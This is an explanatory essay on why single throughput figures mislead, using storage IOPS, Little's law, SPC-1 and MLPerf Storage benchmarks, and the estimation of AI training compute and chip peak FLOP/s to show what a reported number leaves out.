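# Why one throughput number says little about AI hardware, and what storage benchmarks teach about reporting compute

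## Rates, totals and waiting times: the concepts needed

Engineers, buyers and regulators often describe a computing system with a single figure. For a storage device it is the number of input/output operations per second (IOPS), and for an AI chip it is a peak arithmetic speed. For a large AI model it may be the amount of arithmetic used to train it or a test score. These figures are easy to print on a data sheet or write into a statute, but they leave out information. Storage engineers have long held that IOPS mean almost nothing without a response time and a description of the workload. The same doubt applies to AI, and it raises the question of when one number describes a computing system well enough for people to buy it, regulate it or judge it safe.

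### Throughput, response time, workload, operating point

Throughput is the work a system completes per unit of time, but people count the work in different units. In *Fundamentals of Storage Performance Benchmarking* (2015), a set of slides from the storage industry's trade association, SNIA, throughput is another name for IOPS. TechTarget's *IOPS (input/output operations per second)* notes that engineers typically measure throughput in bytes per second, which equals IOPS multiplied by the size of each operation. A drive that completes 64,000 operations a second moves 250 MiB a second if each operation carries 4 KiB, and 1,000 MiB a second if each carries 16 KiB. AI engineers mostly count tokens per second.

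Response time, or latency, is the time from a request to its answer, including any wait in a queue. A request that needs half a millisecond of work takes four milliseconds if it first waits three and a half milliseconds behind other requests.

The workload is the mix, size and pattern of the tasks a system is given, and it should be stated specifically. For example, Digitalisation World's *Understanding datacentre workload quality of service* describes a test that imitates a transaction database with random access, 8 KiB transfers, 65% reads and 35% writes. A different mix would give the same drive different results, so Smith (2024), in *Throughput, IOPs, and Latency Q&A*, advises buyers to pick the benchmark closest to the application they expect to run.

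During that database test, the engineers also vary how many requests are outstanding at once and record IOPS and response time at each level. Each level gives one operating point, which is a combination of load, throughput and response time. A drive has many operating points, and a single published IOPS figure describes only one of them.

The choice matters because people want different things from the same machine. The engineer's blog post *10 Minute Mental Model* compares a computer to a museum. Admitting more visitors spreads the museum's fixed costs over more tickets, while a visitor who never waits has a better day. Similarly, a machine's owner tends to care about spreading its costs over more work, and its user about not having to wait.

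### Little's law

A simple equation connects the two:

requests in progress = throughput × response time

All three quantities are averages over the same period. The equation is named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) illustrates it with a supermarket that opens at 7 a.m. and closes at 11 p.m., and is empty at both times. If 1,600 people shop there in a day and stay half an hour on average, they spend a total of 800 hours in the store. Dividing that total by the 16 opening hours gives an average of 50 people in the store at a time. Multiplying the arrival rate of 100 shoppers an hour by the average stay of half an hour also gives 50.

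That is the whole proof, with numbers in place of letters. It works because a person in the store adds to the headcount and to the waiting time at the same moment. Little writes the law with the arrival rate, but throughput can replace it over a day on which everyone who enters also leaves, because arrivals and completions are then equal. The proof holds whatever order the store serves people in, and even if the flow varies through the day.

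One storage system might have 32 requests in progress on average and answer each in 0.5 ms, while another has 256 in progress and answers each in 4 ms.

32 ÷ 0.0005 s = 64,000 operations per second

256 ÷ 0.004 s = 64,000 operations per second

The two systems have the same headline figure, but the wait is eight times longer on the second. Whether this matters depends on the job. A company that copies its archive overnight can keep hundreds of requests going at once, so both systems will finish at the same time. But a shop whose checkout needs 100 reads, each depending on the last, waits 50 ms on the first system and 400 ms on the second.

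By Little's law, response time equals the number of requests in progress divided by throughput. Response time therefore falls as throughput rises only if the number of requests in progress stays fixed. Benchmarks raise throughput by keeping more requests in progress, and on real benchmarks response time rises too. This joint rise confuses practitioners, and Performance Dynamics' *Little's Law in 3D and Storage Performance* (2012) presents it as a paradox. A graph of only throughput and response time doesn't show the change in the number of requests in progress.

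Little's law has limits. It holds exactly for a period that has already happened; as Little puts it, "we are in the measurement business, not the forecasting business." It concerns averages, so a mean of 4 ms is compatible with some requests that take 40 ms. It also doesn't determine how much waiting a manager should accept in return for more work done. The law is still useful for checking reports, because any two of its three quantities determine the third, while throughput alone does not determine the average wait.

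### Chips, tokens, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip designed for the large number of multiplications and additions that neural networks need. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. A language model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine how it predicts the next token from the preceding ones.

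Training sets those numbers. The model makes a prediction from some text (the forward pass), then the training software works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the parameters. Inference, the use of the finished model, needs only forward passes and leaves the parameters unchanged.

Inference is much like storage. Requests arrive and may queue, and somebody waits for each answer. In training, a developer waits for one very large job, and there is no stream of users. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, reports that this job usually takes two to four months for leading models. Little's law does not help much with training, and people normally quote a total for a training run.

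### FLOP and FLOP/s

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of the kind of number computers use for decimals. FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. The guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) states that work equals rate multiplied by time. Similarly, kilowatts measure the rate of electricity use and kilowatt-hours measure the total, so a kettle's kilowatts can't be compared directly with a household's annual kilowatt-hours.

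People in computing do compare rates with totals, because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" sound alike and many writers use either for both. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* proposes writing FLOP for a total and FLOP/s for a rate instead. A comment under the post gives an example of the confusion. Someone on a chat server had put the human brain at about 10^16 "flops" and the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 10^23, and had concluded that GPT-3 took ten million times more than the brain. But the brain figure is almost certainly a rate, and the GPT-3 figure is a total. Dividing the total by the rate gives ten million seconds, so if the estimate for the brain is right, training GPT-3 took about as much arithmetic as one brain does in a little under four months.

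Older papers often use the petaflop-day, the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s. The unit is a total, although its name sounds like a rate. It equals 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Even a simple count of operations depends on conventions. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum, which hardware often does in one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts this as two FLOP, as chip makers' data sheets do, but some measuring software counts it as one, which halves the total for the same run. Chips also work faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, does not adjust for number format. A run that uses 16-bit numbers therefore has the same total in FLOP as one that performs the same operations on 32-bit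 numbers, even though it is faster.

### Estimating a training total

For most language models a rough total needs only two inputs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, because at each layer the software has to compute both how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each computation takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass. This adds about 4 FLOP, for a total of about 6 per parameter per token.

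Llama 3 comes in a version with 70 billion parameters, and *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025) gives its training data as over 15 trillion tokens. Using those round numbers:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Nvidia's H100 accelerator has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. One such chip, never pausing, would need about 200 years to do this much arithmetic. Ten thousand of them would need a week. The total is the same either way, so it contains no information about how long the run took. (Real chips do pause, and a real run takes considerably longer than this division suggests.)

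The formula leaves out the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues justify this for models whose width, the number of values that represent each token, is much larger than a twelfth of the text length in tokens. The largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384. Most of its training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, for which a twelfth is under 700, so the omission matters little. It does matter for texts of 131,000 tokens, for which a twelfth is nearly 11,000, but these made up only about 5% of the training. For this model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. A model trained mainly on very long texts would need a formula that accounts for text length. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses one that keeps the factor of 6 and adds a term for text length.

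A larger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. The calculation should use only these active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The active count gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times too high and would put the model above the 10^25 threshold in EU law.

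Another way to get the total is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak rate and the fraction of that peak they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods. In one worked example, an image model used 200,000 GPU-hours. If the chips had a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and achieved half of it, as the Commission assumes, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, even when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs.

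Like the 64,000 operations per second, a training total is a single figure that very different systems can share. UberWeb gives the same total, 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, for SmolLM3-3B, with 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, and for LFM-2.5-1.2B, with 1.17 billion parameters and 28 trillion tokens. At about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the smaller model needs well under half as much arithmetic to generate each token. The training total doesn't show this difference, which matters to a company choosing a model to run on phones.

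### Proxies, and three questions to ask of a number

A proxy is something people measure in place of what they care about, usually because the real thing is hard to measure or can't be measured in time. A buyer uses an IOPS figure as a proxy for how a database will behave. A legislator who sets a limit in FLOP is using it as a proxy for what a model will be able to do, and FLOP can be estimated before the model exists.

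How good a proxy is depends on what it stands in for. According to Erben and colleagues, compute in the main phase of training correlates strongly with how well a language model predicts the next token. It correlates less strongly with average performance across many tasks, and it doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. They recommend using compute thresholds to identify the most advanced models, but not to track particular levels of capability. It seems right to be even more cautious about relying on compute when the concern is a single dangerous skill.

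Single numbers are still useful, because they are easy to produce and compare, and a rule needs a threshold. Leaving information out is a flaw only if that information could change what somebody does. So the questions to ask of any such figure are what it measures, under what conditions, and what decision it is meant to inform.

The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP figure above measures the arithmetic done in training. It comes from a formula that ignores text length, counts a multiply-and-add as two operations, and assumes that every parameter is active. This figure and the speed of the chips are most of what a planner needs to budget computer time for a similar run. The figure is less useful for deciding whether the model is safe to release, because it is a proxy for general ability, which is itself only a proxy for the harm the model could do.

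## Storage: why IOPS need a response time and a workload

Storage engineers sometimes compare an IOPS figure given without a response time and a workload to an engine's revolutions per minute. An engine in neutral can spin at 10,000 revolutions per minute while the car stands still, so a buyer also wants to know the torque and power at that speed. Similarly, a drive can complete a huge number of tiny reads that no application needs.

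Some criticisms of bare IOPS figures are stronger than others. Murray (2013), in *Forget IOPS*, quotes the warning in SNIA's dictionary that comparisons across different operation sizes and mixes "may not be very meaningful". Dimitris Krekoukias, in HPE's *An explanation of IOPS and latency*, calls IOPS numbers by themselves "meaningless". Glenn Lockwood, in *IOPS are dumb*, goes further and doubts that anyone could explain the scientific value of one I/O operation.

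Two of these writers have a commercial interest in the argument. Krekoukias sells storage, and complains that rivals' much larger numbers impressed one of his customers. Murray works for SwiftTest, which makes equipment for the more elaborate tests that Murray recommends. Lockwood was testing storage for supercomputers when he wrote his post in 2021, and did not work for a vendor. Most of the argument is arithmetic, which readers can check themselves.

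### How the test changes the figure

The easiest way to raise an IOPS figure is to make each operation smaller. A drive that completes 100,000 operations a second at 4 KiB each moves 0.41 GB/s. At 64 KiB, the same IOPS would require 6.55 GB/s. If the drive's connection to the computer carries only 3 GB/s, it can complete at most about 46,000 operations a second at the larger size, and both figures correctly describe the same drive.

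This conversion gives only a ceiling, because every operation also has a fixed overhead. In Smith's example, a 128-byte file needs a 32-byte request and a 32-byte completion message. The messages take up a third of the transfer, against 1.5% for a 4 KB file. Cutting the block size to an eighth therefore raises IOPS less than eightfold. *Five-Minute Rule 40 Years Later* (Zhang, Mailthody and colleagues, 2025) cites a planned class of flash drives with 50 million IOPS at 512 bytes and 10 million at 4 KB. The smaller blocks bring five times the IOPS, but the drive moves about 26 GB/s instead of 41. Converting a small-block figure to a larger block size is also unreliable. A commenter under the blog post *IOPS Are A Scam* objects to dividing a 4K figure by 16 to get a 64K one, since this ignores the load on the controller and the number of round trips.

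The mix of reads and writes can matter even more. Lockwood measured 1.4 million random reads a second on one flash array but only 29,000 random writes, both at 4 KiB. One reason for such gaps is that many arrays store extra data to survive a disk failure, and must update it with every write. Krekoukias says each random write takes two disk operations under one common scheme (RAID 10) and six under another (RAID 6), unless the array manages writes more cleverly. If an array's disks can perform 12,000 operations a second in total, then under RAID 6 it can serve 12,000 reads a second, or 2,000 writes, or about 4,400 requests in the 65:35 read-write mix typical of a transaction database.

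Some storage requests don't read or write a file's contents. Before a program opens a file, it may look up the file's location, size and permissions, which engineers call metadata. Murray reports that at the web-hosting company Go Daddy, metadata made up 94% of operations on the file storage, reads 5% and writes 1%. SwiftTest has an interest in showing that simple tests miss things, but if these numbers are roughly right, a test of only reads and writes would miss most of the operations Go Daddy's storage handles.

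Order matters too. A hard disk has to move an arm and wait for the platter to turn, which limits it to 100 or 200 random operations a second, while neighbouring blocks need hardly any movement. Flash has no moving parts, but the gap persists. Lockwood's array read 5.7 GB/s in small random pieces and 41 GB/s sequentially. For writes the figures were 0.12 and 27 GB/s. (Sequential tests generally use larger operations as well, so order alone doesn't account for the whole difference.)

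Queue depth is the number of requests that the tester keeps outstanding. Louwrentius' *Understanding IOPS, Latency and Storage Performance* explains that a longer queue raises a disk's IOPS, because the disk can pick an order that shortens the arm's travel, but also raises average latency. Flash drives benefit from a longer queue because they contain many chips, and a single request occupies only one or a few of them. Krekoukias cites a vendor's claim of 250,000 IOPS at 20 ms, with the fine print that this takes 5,000 parallel threads. Little's law gives the same number: 250,000 × 0.020 s = 5,000. A customer with 50 threads would get only 50,000 IOPS even if the response time fell to 1 ms.

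Caching produces the most inflated numbers. A cache is a small, fast memory in front of the storage, and a test whose data fits inside it measures the memory. Network Computing's *More on Performance Metrics* describes vendors who exploit this by running a simple test program against a very small logical disk. Lockwood shows how easily the same thing happens by accident. He wrote 4 KiB pieces at random places in files for 45 seconds, and the test program reported 2.6 million write IOPS, but most of the data was still in the memory of the machines doing the writing. Waiting for everything to reach the storage took another 850 seconds. Averaged over the full 895 seconds, the rate was about 130,000 IOPS. Even that figure doesn't measure random writing, because the machines used the extra time to rearrange the random writes into large sequential ones. With the cache switched off, the rate fell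 by almost half from 130,000, to less than a thirtieth of the original 2.6 million.

For some uses a realistic test includes a cache, so Lockwood seems right to reject the idea that the uncached figure is the true one. Lockwood's reason is that hardly any scientific program writes small random pieces and bypasses the cache. But a buyer can't assume that the cache will help. Newman (2016), in *Why Workloads Matter More Than IOPS or Streaming*, recalls that an earlier generation of disk controllers relied on most data being in cache, and some performed badly when it wasn't.

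Finally, a flash drive is faster when new than it will be later. Flash can't overwrite data in place, so the drive writes to an empty page and marks the old copy as stale. It can only erase pages in large groups. Once a new drive runs out of empty pages, it has to copy the remaining good data out of a group and erase the group before it can accept more writes, and this competes with the user's requests. When Xssist tested Intel's X25-E drive in 2010 with small random requests, 70% of them reads, the drive started at about 10,000 IOPS and fell to 4,000 after eight minutes. From about the fiftieth minute, it stayed between 3,000 and 4,000 for the rest of the test, which lasted more than eight hours. A five-minute test would have missed this last condition, which engineers call the steady state.

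Honest reporting can also produce very different figures. Lockwood published two read figures for the same model of array, a projected 600,000 IOPS and a measured 1.4 million. The lower figure is based on a test that ran for 180 seconds with 21 client machines, and the higher one comes from a test that ran for 69 seconds with 32. He prefers the higher figure because, he argues, real bursts of random reading are short, but he admits that people would call it dishonest if he worked for a vendor.

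### The load-response curve

Even for a fully specified workload, response time changes with load. A drive that handles one request at a time is the simplest model that shows why. If each request takes S seconds of work on average, and X requests arrive per second at random moments, the drive is busy for a fraction U = X × S of the time, called its utilization.

A new request has to wait for those already there and then for its own service. If it finds N requests on average, each of which needs S seconds, its response time is

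R = S + N × S

(The request in service is already partly done, but if service times vary in the way that the standard model assumes, the remaining time also averages S.) Little's law gives N = X × R, so N × S equals U × R. Substituting this gives R = S + U × R, and therefore

R = S ÷ (1 − U)

With a service time of 0.1 ms, the drive can't exceed 10,000 IOPS, and the formula gives:

| IOPS | Utilization | Response time | Requests in progress |
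|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.2 ms | 1 |
| 9,000 | 90% | 1 ms | 9 |
| 9,900 | 99% | 10 ms | 99 |
| 9,990 | 99.9% | 100 ms | 999 |

Going from 9,000 to 9,900 IOPS raises throughput by 10% but multiplies the response time by ten. The vendor of this drive could advertise nearly 10,000 IOPS and a response time of 0.1 ms. Each figure is true at some load, but no customer will get both at once, so the two have to be measured at the same load.

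Real devices differ from the model, but the curve keeps its general shape. A flash drive serves many requests at once, so its curve stays flat for longer and then rises more sharply, and bursts of arrivals make waits longer than the formula predicts. *Storage Performance Benchmarking* (Cantrell and Rogov, 2015), written by employees of the storage vendors NetApp and EMC, plots curves for two systems that can both deliver 9,000 operations a second. At that load, one has a response time of 10 ms and the other 17 ms. The graph also marks a band of acceptable latency. A buyer who knows the band can read off how many operations a second each system delivers within it, which is more useful than knowing the maximum.

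### When the wait decides

Krekoukias describes an Oracle database on a system delivering about 15,000 IOPS at a latency of 25 ms. The database's records showed that it spent most of its waiting time on storage. He judged that more IOPS would be welcome, but that only much lower latency would improve performance significantly. A database often has to finish one read before it can start the next, and a higher maximum throughput doesn't shorten that wait.

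The database also reached only 15,000 IOPS partly because responses were slow. By Little's law, about 375 requests were in progress at a time. If the database had kept that many in progress with a 5 ms response time, it would have reached 75,000 IOPS. Someone who took 15,000 IOPS to be what this database needed would have bought the wrong replacement.

The other case had an explicit latency limit. A credit card processor ran a fraud check while the shop waited for authorization, and found that the check was fast enough only if storage latency stayed under 4 ms. The evidence is thin, because Network Computing takes the story from a commenter on Krekoukias's blog who had worked for the processor. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact number. An array that offers a million IOPS at 10 ms is too slow for that job, while one that offers 50,000 at 2 ms might be enough.

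Krekoukias notes that backup jobs tolerate latency well and usually need bytes per second more than IOPS. Leaving out the response time does little harm to someone buying backup storage.

An average response time can also hide slow requests. Network Computing makes this point about systems that combine flash with slower disks. If 90% of requests take 0.5 ms from flash and 10% take 10 ms from disk, the mean is about 1.5 ms, well within the card processor's limit, but one request in ten far exceeds that limit. Some benchmarks, such as those of the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), therefore report the 90th percentile and the maximum as well as the mean.

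### Benchmarks with fixed conditions

The industry has responded mainly by writing the missing conditions into a standard test. The Storage Performance Council, a non-profit dating from 1998 (*Storage Industry Gains Valuable Tool to Measure Next Generation Solutions*, 2017), released the first version of its SPC-1 benchmark in 2001. Most of its members sell storage, so the companies that have to follow the rules largely wrote them.

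The Storage Performance Council's *SPC Benchmark 1 (SPC-1) Official Specification* (2020) runs to 102 pages, most of which cover what an IOPS figure alone leaves out. The test divides the storage into three units that imitate parts of a business application, and the specification sets the pattern of requests to each, including a distribution of transfer sizes. The system has to reach a steady state, and a separate test checks that it keeps the data it has accepted. The vendor has to publish prices and a full disclosure report with the configuration and results. An auditor certifies the measurements, and then other Council members review them. Vendors also report latency at several levels of load, up to the maximum.

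The revision history suggests how vendors can inflate a result. Since January 2017 the rules have required protection against the failure of any single component, which lowers performance, and disclosure of compression and deduplication (the removal of repeated data). Krekoukias had seen a vendor base a claim on a test that fed only zeros to a controller that compresses data.

He also gives an example of how much the conditions matter. Hitachi Data Systems advertised 4 million IOPS for an array without stating the operation size, the mix of operations or the latency. The same model achieved almost 270,000 IOPS in the audited SPC-1 test, about a fifteenth of the advertised figure. Both numbers may well be accurate, but a customer who sized a database system by the first would have bought far too little hardware.

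Some tests enforce a condition as well as reporting it. JetStress, which simulates an email server, fails any system whose latency exceeds 20 ms. SPC-1C is a version of SPC-1 for individual components. According to Electronic Design's *Test Your SSDs For Consistent Performance*, an SPC-1C result is void if throughput drops below 95% of the reported figure at any point during a long run under sustained load. The tester then measures response times at lower loads, because a device runs below its peak much of the time and can perform poorly there too.

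SNIA has its own method for testing individual flash drives. According to Digitalisation World, the main requirements are a reference computer with known hardware and software, parameters that match the intended application, and disclosure of the settings in a standard format. Before measuring, the tester has to write to the drive until it reaches the steady state for the workload being tested, because a drive that has settled under large sequential writes will change again when small random writes begin. The revision notes to SNIA's *Solid State Storage Performance Test Specification* (2010) record fuller instructions for detecting the steady state.

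An informative result can still fit on one line. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC, 2026) lists a Pure Storage system that ran 6,300 simulated AI image jobs at 616,129 MB/s, with an overall response time of 0.97 ms. The line includes the throughput, response time and workload name, with a link to the full configuration.

### MLPerf Storage

Lockwood thinks the real measure of storage performance is how long an application has to wait for data before it can resume computing. He expected this idea to puzzle most vendors. MLPerf Storage, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes close to measuring this wait for AI training.

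In *Enabling AI Storage Benchmark Evolution at the Pace of AI*, Vaske (2026), an engineer at the memory and drive maker Micron, describes two difficulties that the designers faced. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so few storage companies can afford enough to load a large system. Public datasets are also too small. The one used in a standard test of recommendation models takes up 1 TB, while Meta has described training jobs that read more than 25,000 TB.

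The designers avoided both problems by simulating the dataset and the accelerator. The test program creates artificial files with the same distribution of sizes as a real dataset, and enough of them that caching can't help much. A test computer then reads a batch of files as if for training. NVIDIA (2026) explains that instead of running the model, the program waits for as long as a particular accelerator would have taken to process the batch, then requests the next one. If the next batch isn't ready, the simulated accelerator is idle.

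MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines the score as the highest throughput at which the accelerators stay busy at least 90% of the time. If a batch takes 100 ms to process, the storage can delay the accelerator by about 11 ms per batch and still pass. Testers report the throughput in samples per second and megabytes per second, along with the number of simulated accelerators. A company training a similar model on 80 accelerators of the simulated type then knows that it needs a system that supported at least 80 in the test.

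In September 2026, MLCommons published 143 results from 19 organizations for version 3.0 of its MLPerf Storage benchmark. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* gives the leading scores for training 3D U-Net, a model that outlines structures in medical scans. These tests simulated Nvidia's B200 accelerator.

| System | Read throughput (GiB/s) | Simulated B200s | GiB/s per B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YanRongTech F9000X | 543.9 | 99 | 5.5 |
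| TuringData F9200 | 541.5 | 96 | 5.6 |
| UBIX UbiPower18000 | 454.1 | 80 | 5.7 |
| Suzhou Zishan Longlin | 433.4 | 80 | 5.4 |
| FarmGPU | 406.7 | 75 | 5.4 |
| Azure Managed Lustre | 379.1 | 70 | 5.4 |

The last column, which comes from dividing the other two, hardly varies, so for this one workload throughput and the number of accelerators give almost the same information. The small differences presumably reflect how far above 90% utilization each system kept its accelerators. UBIX and Suzhou Zishan Longlin both fed 80 accelerators, but UBIX delivered 5% more data, so its accelerators would have been idle less.

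The score depends heavily on the test conditions. Version 2.0 simulated the older H100, which processes each batch more slowly and so needs less data per second. StorageReview therefore warns against comparing scores across the two versions. The workload also has a large effect. Version 3.0 added a test of the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a language model stores to avoid reprocessing earlier text. With the whole cache on storage, a system from Everpure (formerly Pure Storage) reached 85,736 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion parameters and 33,403 for one with 70 billion. Vaske explains that the tester in this test adds simultaneous queries until the responses become too slow, which amounts to reading the load-response curve at a chosen response-time limit.

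Better rules can't fix gaps in participation. VAST Data, WEKA and DDN, which StorageReview counts as the winners of the largest AI storage contracts, submitted nothing in this round. Vendors skip rounds for ordinary reasons, so their absence isn't evidence that their systems are slow. But the benchmark doesn't help a buyer choose between those three.

### Drives with 100 million IOPS

Drive makers have started a new contest over headline IOPS because of AI. In August 2026 Kioxia (2026) announced the GP1 series, with up to 10 million random reads a second, and said the design would scale to 100 million in later generations. Tom's Hardware puts ordinary data-centre drives at 3 to 4 million.

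The GP1 figure is for operations of 512 bytes, so it amounts to 5.1 GB/s. Haratsch (2025), in slides for the chip company Marvell, notes that designers of ordinary drives typically aim for high performance at 4 KB. If the 3 to 4 million refers to that size, an ordinary drive moves 12 to 16 GB/s, more than twice as much as the GP1. The same problem affects the claim in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Kioxia target 100 million IOPS SSD in 2027* that the planned drive would have 33 times the IOPS of existing drives. A reader pointed out below the article that the gain in bandwidth is only about fourfold, but fairly added that existing drives wouldn't run eight times faster with 512-byte operations, so the real advantage at that size is more than fourfold.

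Whether the small operations are a trick depends on the workload. If a program needs 512 bytes from each of a million scattered places, a drive that fetches 4 KB every time reads eight times as much data as it needs to, and IOPS at 512 bytes is the right measure. Kioxia argues on its marketing page that AI inference often works like this, and Haratsch also reports that some inference workloads make random reads smaller than 4 KB. The claim is plausible, though both companies sell parts for such drives. Training on large files, as in the 3D U-Net test, would gain little from small reads.

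The size of the promised improvement also depends on the speed assumed for an ordinary drive. Kioxia's page gives about 6 million IOPS for high-end data-centre drives, but the demonstration on the same page shows a conventional drive at around 13 million. The promised 100 million is therefore an improvement of about 33, 17 or 8 times, depending on the baseline. The demonstration passed 107 million using an emulator, and no drive on sale comes near that speed.

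A drive's link to the computer also limits how many reads it can deliver. A hundred million 512-byte reads a second would require 51 GB/s. Haratsch calculates that the link can carry about 27.5 GB/s, or 53.7 million such reads a second, under PCIe 6, the standard for which Kioxia designed the GP1. This explains why the race to 100 million depends on the next version, PCIe 7, as Downing (2026) reports in *Enterprise SSD roadmaps examined*. Kioxia's forthcoming GP2 has a lower rating of more than 18 million random reads a second, according to Downing's November 2026 article on the flash memory it will use.

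Kioxia also states on its page that IOPS directly affect a system's responsiveness, which is only partly true. By the formula above, a faster drive under the same load has a lower utilization, so requests wait less. But a maker can also raise IOPS by adding more chips that work in parallel, which doesn't speed up a single read on an idle drive. The new drives do use faster flash. Tom's Hardware reports a read latency of 3 to 5 microseconds, compared with 40 to 100 for ordinary drives, and for some buyers this improvement may matter more than the IOPS. However, these figures are for the flash itself. If a drive needs 1,000 requests in progress to reach 10 million IOPS, its average response time at that speed is 100 microseconds, so a buyer should ask for the response time at the advertised load.

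### Is "meaningless" too strong?

IOPS alone is enough to compare drives under one fixed test. Suppose a reviewer tests every drive in its steady state with random 4 KiB reads and always keeps exactly 32 requests outstanding. Little's law then gives the average response time from the IOPS. A drive with 400,000 IOPS has an average response time of 80 microseconds, and one with 200,000 IOPS has an average of 160, so the drive with the higher IOPS also has the shorter average wait. Krekoukias argues that there is no standard way to measure IOPS. That is much truer of large storage systems than of single drives, for which Lockwood says a standard tool exists.

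IBM, which sells storage and took part in the Storage Performance Council, defends standard benchmarks by comparing them to official mileage figures for cars. Few drivers will get exactly the official mileage, but the figures are good enough to narrow down a choice if the cars rank in the same order on the road as in the test. This defence is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the order holding, and load-response curves can cross. One array might reach 12,000 IOPS but sit behind a network that adds 2 ms to every request, while another stops at 10,000 without that delay. A test of maximum IOPS ranks the first array higher, even though the second would be better for a buyer who needs 5,000 IOPS and short response times.

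An unqualified figure can also be enough to reject a product. Vendors choose flattering conditions, so an advertised maximum is usually an upper limit. A buyer whose database needs 200,000 IOPS can rule out a product advertised at 150,000. But an advertised figure above 200,000 doesn't show that the product is fast enough, and the critics worry that buyers will assume it does.

Lockwood is scornful of IOPS but accepts them in two situations. The first is when a provider rents out raw storage to customers whose programs it can't see. IOPS measure what this provider sells, which is reading and writing blocks. The second is when judging how much load a shared system can take before everyone notices. He found that about 4,096 processes making random requests could saturate a small flash file system. On a cluster of 728 computers with 128 processor cores each, one user with 32 of the computers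 could do this and slow down everyone on the other 696. IOPS are useful here because many small unrelated jobs together look like random requests.

Even when IOPS are the right quantity for a decision, the advertised maximum can give the wrong answer. The "five-minute rule" of 1987 helps decide whether to keep a piece of data in memory or fetch it from storage each time. In its simplest form, the break-even interval is the drive's cost per unit of IOPS divided by the cost of the memory that the data would occupy. Take a $2,000 drive with 10 million IOPS and memory at $5 per gigabyte (round numbers for illustration). For a 4 KB block, the costs are $0.0002 and $0.00002, so the break-even interval is 10 seconds. A block that programs read every 15 seconds should stay on the drive. But if the application needs quick responses and the drive can provide them only up to 5 million IOPS, the cost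 per usable unit of IOPS doubles and the interval becomes 20 seconds, so the same block belongs in memory. Zhang and colleagues revise the rule along these lines, limiting the drive's IOPS to what the computer can handle while keeping the slowest responses within a target time. Their results come from models and simulation, not finished drives.

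## Training: peak FLOP/s against the time a run takes

A developer who rents chips to train a model wants to know when the run will finish and what it will cost. The chip's data sheet lists peak FLOP/s, the highest arithmetic rate the chip could reach in a given number format if it never waited for data. Chip makers don't need to run a program to get this figure, because they can calculate it from the design:

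peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × cycles per second

Nvidia's H100 has 528 units for multiplying matrices. In a 16-bit format, each unit completes 512 multiply-and-adds per cycle, or 1,024 FLOP, and runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these figures together gives a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (1 TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s). The first matrix units of this kind, in 2017, completed 64 multiply-and-adds per cycle, an eighth as many, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

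The clock speed in the formula is the chip's "boost" speed, which a hot chip may not sustain. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, a guide to comparing chips, therefore suggests running large matrix multiplications for 48 hours while watching the power draw.

### One chip, many speeds

The number of operations a chip can do per cycle depends on the number format. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers takes up less of the chip than one for 16-bit numbers, so more of them fit. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak rate but reduces precision. Wccftech reproduces Nvidia's specifications for its newest data-centre chip, Rubin. One PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s.

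| Format | Peak rate of one Rubin chip (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| 4-bit (FP4), inference | 50 |
| 4-bit (FP4), training | 35 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 17.5 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 4 |
| 32-bit (FP32) | 0.13 |
| 64-bit (FP64) | 0.033 |

The top figure is about 1,500 times the bottom one. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the rate, but going from FP16 to FP8 more than quadruples it. Speed also depends on the type of number, since the same chip handles 8-bit integers at a seventieth of its rate for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

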